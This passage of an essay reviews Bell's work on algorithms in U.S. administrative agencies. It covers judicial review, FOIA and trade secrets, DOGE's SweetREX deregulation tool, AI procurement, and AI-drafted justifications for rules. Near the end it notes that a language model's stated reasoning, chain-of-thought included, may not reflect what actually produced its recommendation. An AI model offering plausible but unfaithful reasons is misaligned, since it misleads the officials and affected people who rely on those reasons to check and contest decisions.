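Their argument covers only algorithms whose predictions people cannot understand or check independently. Bell's printed grid is readable, so an excluded driver could find out exactly which traits counted. But the driver still wouldn't know why those traits mattered, and the argument from respect seems to apply to that omission too.

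Sarid and Ben-Zvi also worry about the cumulative effect of many such decisions. Weber used "disenchantment" for the conviction that people could, if they wished, find out how the conditions of their lives work without appealing to mysterious forces. A bureaucracy that gives reasons supports that conviction. Widespread use of inscrutable algorithms could weaken it, an effect Sarid and Ben-Zvi call "the re-enchantment of the artificial". The mystery would come from rational calculation that people can no longer follow, much like Bell's "empirical magic".

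Bell presents this as a danger rather than a certainty, and accepts that greater accuracy may outweigh the harm. His evidence that it has begun is thin, consisting mainly of studies of how people talk about AI, including their use of the phrase "blessed by the algorithm". His argument about the individual applicant doesn't depend on that evidence.

### Reviewing the process

Courts that can't assess an algorithm's results might instead review how the agency built and tested it. Bell sees the appeal, particularly when the evidence would support either decision. But judges are rarely technical experts. Bell recalls that they faced a similar difficulty when Congress gave agencies more scientific work, and that they responded with "hard look" review, checking that an agency had considered the relevant factors, ignored irrelevant ones and let the public take part. Bell quotes Judge David Bazelon,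 who argued in 1976 that judges without the necessary expertise should focus on an agency's procedures.

*Vermont Yankee* (1978) limits the usefulness of that precedent. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in which Bazelon had written, and held that courts generally can't impose procedures on agencies beyond those the law requires. Coglianese and Lehr note that courts cannot compel cross-examination of an agency's evidence. A judge could still find that an agency with no test results had failed to justify its algorithm, but probably couldn't order its engineers to answer questions at a hearing.

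### Secret law and trade secrets

Outside review also depends on what the agency discloses. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to government records, with exceptions. Bell says courts applying it have struggled to prevent "secret law" (rules an agency follows but does not publish) without helping people evade the law. If the Securities and Exchange Commission revealed which trading patterns its programs look for, insider traders could avoid those patterns.

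Bell adds that published enforcement criteria may in effect replace the law they are meant to enforce. Companies would aim to satisfy the algorithm, and wealthy, sophisticated ones would be better at this. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected one exemption that agencies had used to withhold such material, but another still protects law enforcement records whose release could help people circumvent the law. Coglianese and Lehr think agencies might use this second exemption even for a model that helped write a regulation, if part of the model predicted who would break that regulation.

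Disclosure is even harder when a private company owns the algorithm, because the Act also protects trade secrets and confidential business information. A 2019 Supreme Court decision expanded that protection. Coglianese and Lehr encourage agencies to release what they can, such as earlier versions of an algorithm and charts of how its predictions change with each variable. They expect that a contractor could often keep its optimisation method secret while the agency published the objective function. The public would then know the "why" of a decision but not necessarily the "how". For an excluded truck driver, the "why" would be that the agency wanted fewer crashes, which would not explain how credit scores relate to crashes.

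## How the essay has been cited and how its forecast has fared

Few later writers have discussed Bell's essay at length, and no one seems to have published a sustained critique of it. Two works that cite it give a more hopeful view of AI in government than Bell does.

### Tushnet's reconstructed state

In his introduction to the *Daedalus* issue, Tushnet describes three possible futures for government through agencies. In a deconstructed administrative state, Congress would regulate through detailed statutes instead of leaving agencies to work out the rules. "Tweaking" would keep the present system but remove some requirements that courts have added to it. Reconstruction would create new ways of governing, such as assemblies of randomly chosen citizens who write regulations. Tushnet thinks AI, as Bell and Coglianese discuss it, offers "some hints of possibilities" for reconstruction and might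 soon provide "something like a proof of concept".

This fits Coglianese, who defends automation, better than Bell, who ends by telling agencies what they must fix first. Tushnet admits in a note to lacking expertise, but suspects that better-informed people could find the proof of concept in projects already running. The federal tools of 2020 are poor candidates for that proof because they left the decisions to officials.

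### Checking results without understanding the machine

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, cite Bell three times. The first citation supports the idea that AI ideally continues what Weber called rationalisation, in which organisations come to run on explicit procedures and records. It reflects only the hopeful part of Bell's essay. The second supports the common view that agencies need to be able to explain decisions before they bring AI into them, and the third supports the point that AI influences how officials use their remaining discretion.

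Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can take responsibility for a system's results without understanding its inner workings. Officials need "functional evaluation", which means checking that the system does its job. If a program highlights the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both to see whether it is right. Managers already oversee whole departments without knowing everything that happens inside them. Schmitz and Bryson think such checks will always be possible as long as people can read both the laws agencies work from and the results they produce.

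This is a good answer to Bell for a tool like Insight, Social Security's program for checking draft decisions. If Insight flags a citation to a regulation that doesn't exist, the adjudicator can look it up. But it doesn't work for Bell's truck drivers, because nobody can check a single driver's risk score that way. Schmitz and Bryson hold that nobody can fairly take credit or blame for a result that people cannot verify, at least within a range of certainty fixed in advance. By that standard, the trucking agency would first have to establish how often its scores mislead. Their framework is therefore stricter about Bell's hardest cases than its optimistic tone suggests.

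Schmitz and Bryson also question Bell's assumption that differences between officials are a defect that algorithms might cure. Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they argue that an agency benefits from employing people with different moral outlooks, who correct one another and sometimes question their instructions. If one system replaces these people, the agency may be less able to resist extreme policies. This argument is more persuasive about the officials who write and repeal rules than about disability judges. It hardly justifies the wide gap between those judges' award rates, since an applicant's income shouldn't depend on which judge the office assigns.

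### The forecast

In his closing paragraph, Bell predicts that AI could reduce the number and status of line officials, and that agencies will have to grapple with making it more transparent and intuitive before it makes "significant in-roads". He prefaces these predictions with a warning that technology "tends to make fools of those who venture predictions".

The second prediction has fared badly if it is about what agencies will do rather than what courts will let them do. In The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, Arvind Salem cites Government Accountability Office figures showing that federal uses of AI doubled between 2023 and 2024, and that uses of generative AI grew ninefold. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), agencies have since reported more than 3,600 uses, including several hundred that they classed as "high-impact". These counts don't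 show how much any one use matters, but agencies clearly did not wait for a solution to the problem of opacity.

Bell predicted that opaque algorithms would make it harder for agencies to persuade Congress and the president's staff, including the Office of Management and Budget, that their decisions are sound. He may have misjudged where the pressure on agencies would come from. By 2025 the executive branch's leaders were directing agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI". An agency head under orders to adopt a tool has less reason to worry that superiors will find it hard to understand.

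### SweetREX

The clearest test of the forecast so far is SweetREX, a regulation-cutting tool from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk. beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming to Slash US Government Regulation* reproduces part of a *Wired* report on a call with staff from several agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency. Christopher Sweet, the tool's main developer, who had until recently been a third-year student at the University of Chicago, told the staff that it ran primarily on Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

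In summer 2025 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) received a presentation on the tool. The group Democracy Forward obtained the slides through the Freedom of Information Act. According to FedScoop, the slides described eliminating regulations, based on the tool's recommendations, as "the default case" for HUD's legal and policy staff.

James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours strong regulation, say in *FAR from the APA* (*Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, June 2026) that DOGE used SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations. DOGE also reportedly used it to write all of the deregulatory measures at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Staff who disagreed with a recommendation had to explain why in writing.

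The tool was nonbinding in Bell's terms because staff could override it, but they had to write a memo each time they did, while agreeing took no effort. A lawyer who wanted to keep 200 of 1,000 sections would have had to write 200 memos. Requiring reasons is a sensible precaution against the uneven judgment that Bell feared overrides would bring back, but here only people who wanted to keep a rule had to give them. An agency that wanted careful decisions would have required reasons whether or not staff wanted to keep the rule.

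SweetREX also appeared in rulemaking, where Bell expected least from machine learning because the work involves value judgments and questions about causes. Language models have made the work easier to automate, since regulations are text. Politics probably mattered too. The administration wanted to eliminate half of all federal rules within a year of President Trump's inauguration, so its leaders had made the main value judgment before anyone ran the program. Questions about causes remained, such as what would happen to tenants if HUD dropped a particular rule, and a language model's fluent answer may be wrong.

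Whether Bell was right about the courts depends on how they decide challenges to rules made with AI. Courts apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test to repeals as well as to new rules. In SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), former federal officials warn that judges may overturn actions in which agencies used AI. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports a similar concern that such decisions will be harder to explain and defend. These warnings are about future cases and don't show how judges will rule.

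### Staff cuts

Federal agencies lost staff as AI arrived, but that alone doesn't confirm Bell's other prediction. Fortune (2025), citing *Wired*, reported in March 2025 that DOGE had given a chatbot called GSAi to about 1,500 federal workers while it was cutting the workforce. The chatbot had been in development for months, and about 150 people had tried it in February. It was meant for "general" tasks. A tool so new and limited is unlikely to have made many officials redundant.

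Bell imagined that an agency would adopt an algorithm and then find that it needed fewer people. But agencies that have already lost staff may also turn to AI to get through the remaining work. That would be worse for oversight, because the cuts would also leave fewer people to check the results. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes the Trump administration as "working at cross-purposes with itself" on the government's capacity to administer.

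Bell's point about status has more support. HUD's lawyers kept their jobs reviewing regulations, but a program's recommendation stood unless they defended a different view.

### Buying a model

As of 2020, agencies had built most of their algorithms themselves. Salem cites a later Government Accountability Office finding that more than half of the selected agencies it studied were mainly buying generative AI instead of developing it. Goodwin and Salem argue that the law on government purchasing makes it harder to find out how these systems work. Agencies usually buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, under which they are supposed to buy commercial goods where suitable ones exist, on much the same terms as any other customer. A supplier therefore doesn't have to reveal how it trained its model.

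Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main statute on how agencies make decisions, an agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Language models learn from collections of text that include online forums with racist and sexist material, and an agency can't easily tell whether any of this text affected a recommendation. Goodwin and Salem conclude that agencies generally cannot use Part 12 to buy a model for rulemaking and still follow the APA. They propose using Part 15, a slower procedure that lets agencies negotiate for information about training and for the right to audit.

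That conclusion seems too strong. A list of training data would show that a model was trained on racist posts along with much of the rest of the internet, but not whether those posts influenced its advice on a housing rule. HUD could learn more by giving the model versions of a rule that differ only in the group protected and checking whether its recommendation changes. It could run this test on a commercial product without knowing the supplier's secrets. Negotiated contracts would still help if they gave agencies audit logs or stopped suppliers from changing a model after an agency had tested it.

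### Reasons on request

Bell wrote about programs that produce a category or a number, but a language model can also write a defense of its recommendation in the style of an agency's lawyers. It could quickly draft the intuitive link that Bell thought courts would demand for the truck-driver rule, perhaps that drivers in debt accept too many shifts and sleep badly. This explanation sounds reasonable, and the agency could put it in the rule without knowing whether it was true.

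Salem points out that the reason a model gives for a result is not guaranteed to be the one that produced it. Salem compares this to pretext, where an agency gives an official reason that isn't its real one. In Notice & Comment, Ping starts from the premise that a model "generally can't explain itself" and considers whether chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning step by step, could solve the black box problem. The written steps are also text that the model has generated, though they may look like a record of how it reached its answer.

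A reason for a regulation can be useful even if it played no part in the model's recommendation. A drivers' association could do little with a bare correlation, but given the agency's explanation, it could collect data on debt and working hours and perhaps show that the explanation was false. If the explanation withstood that test, the agency would have a sound reason for its rule. Individual decisions are different because an applicant who loses a disability benefit wants to correct whatever went wrong in their own case, and a plausible reason that played no part in the decision would lead them to challenge the wrong thing.

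Some decisions need little explanation. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a traffic ticket based on video of a car passing a red light, for which a simple description is enough. It also describes automated decisions on sport fishing licences as acceptable if applicants can appeal to a person within a reasonable time and distance. Bell's concern about explanations is therefore strongest where the stakes are high and the facts alone don't make the reasons for a decision clear.

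### Judging the rule or how the agency made it

Lawyers disagree about whether courts should look behind an agency's written reasons. Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* includes the view that the APA lets agencies use computers to gather evidence and even to recommend policies. The agency must still base the final rule on evidence, respond to significant comments and explain the rule coherently. If it does, a court probably won't examine how it used AI, unless something outside the rule suggests that it relied on AI too much.

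On the other side, lawyers at the group Governing for Impact argue in Notice & Comment that the APA can plausibly be read to require substantive human involvement. On that reading, an agency could not let a model write a rule, justify it and answer public comments while officials merely signed off. Another Notice & Comment post falls in between. It finds no categorical ban on AI and notes that agencies already hire contractors to read and summarise comments. But a judge who already doubts an agency's reasons might decide against the agency on learning that AI helped produce them.

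The first view is probably the better guide to most cases, because courts have long been reluctant to investigate what officials were thinking. Salem argues against giving AI the same leeway, since courts have to tolerate human imperfection because agencies need people, and that reason doesn't extend to AI, which agencies can do without. Officials also swear an oath, and the law protects those who speak candidly or report wrongdoing. These safeguards still apply when an official seriously reviews a model's draft, so Salem's objection is strongest when the review is a formality. The HUD slides, with elimination as the default, are the sort of outside evidence that could persuade even a cautious court to ask whether the review was a formality.

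The public saw those slides only because an outside group requested them. Bell's worries about notice and comment assumed commenters would at least know that the agency had used an algorithm. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, suggests using the comment process to find out. Governing for Impact did this when the Office of Personnel Management proposed a rule on career officials in policy jobs. It asked whether the agency had used AI, with which product and prompts, what the output was, and how staff had checked and used it.

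Ascher bases the request on existing law, which requires agencies to disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposed rule and to explain the assumptions in their computer models. Ascher accepts that this duty may not cover every use of AI, but thinks agencies probably have to give a reasoned response to comments that argue for disclosure. An agency could answer most of Governing for Impact's questions from its own records. The group also asked what data the makers used to train the product, which an agency that bought it under Part 12 may not know.
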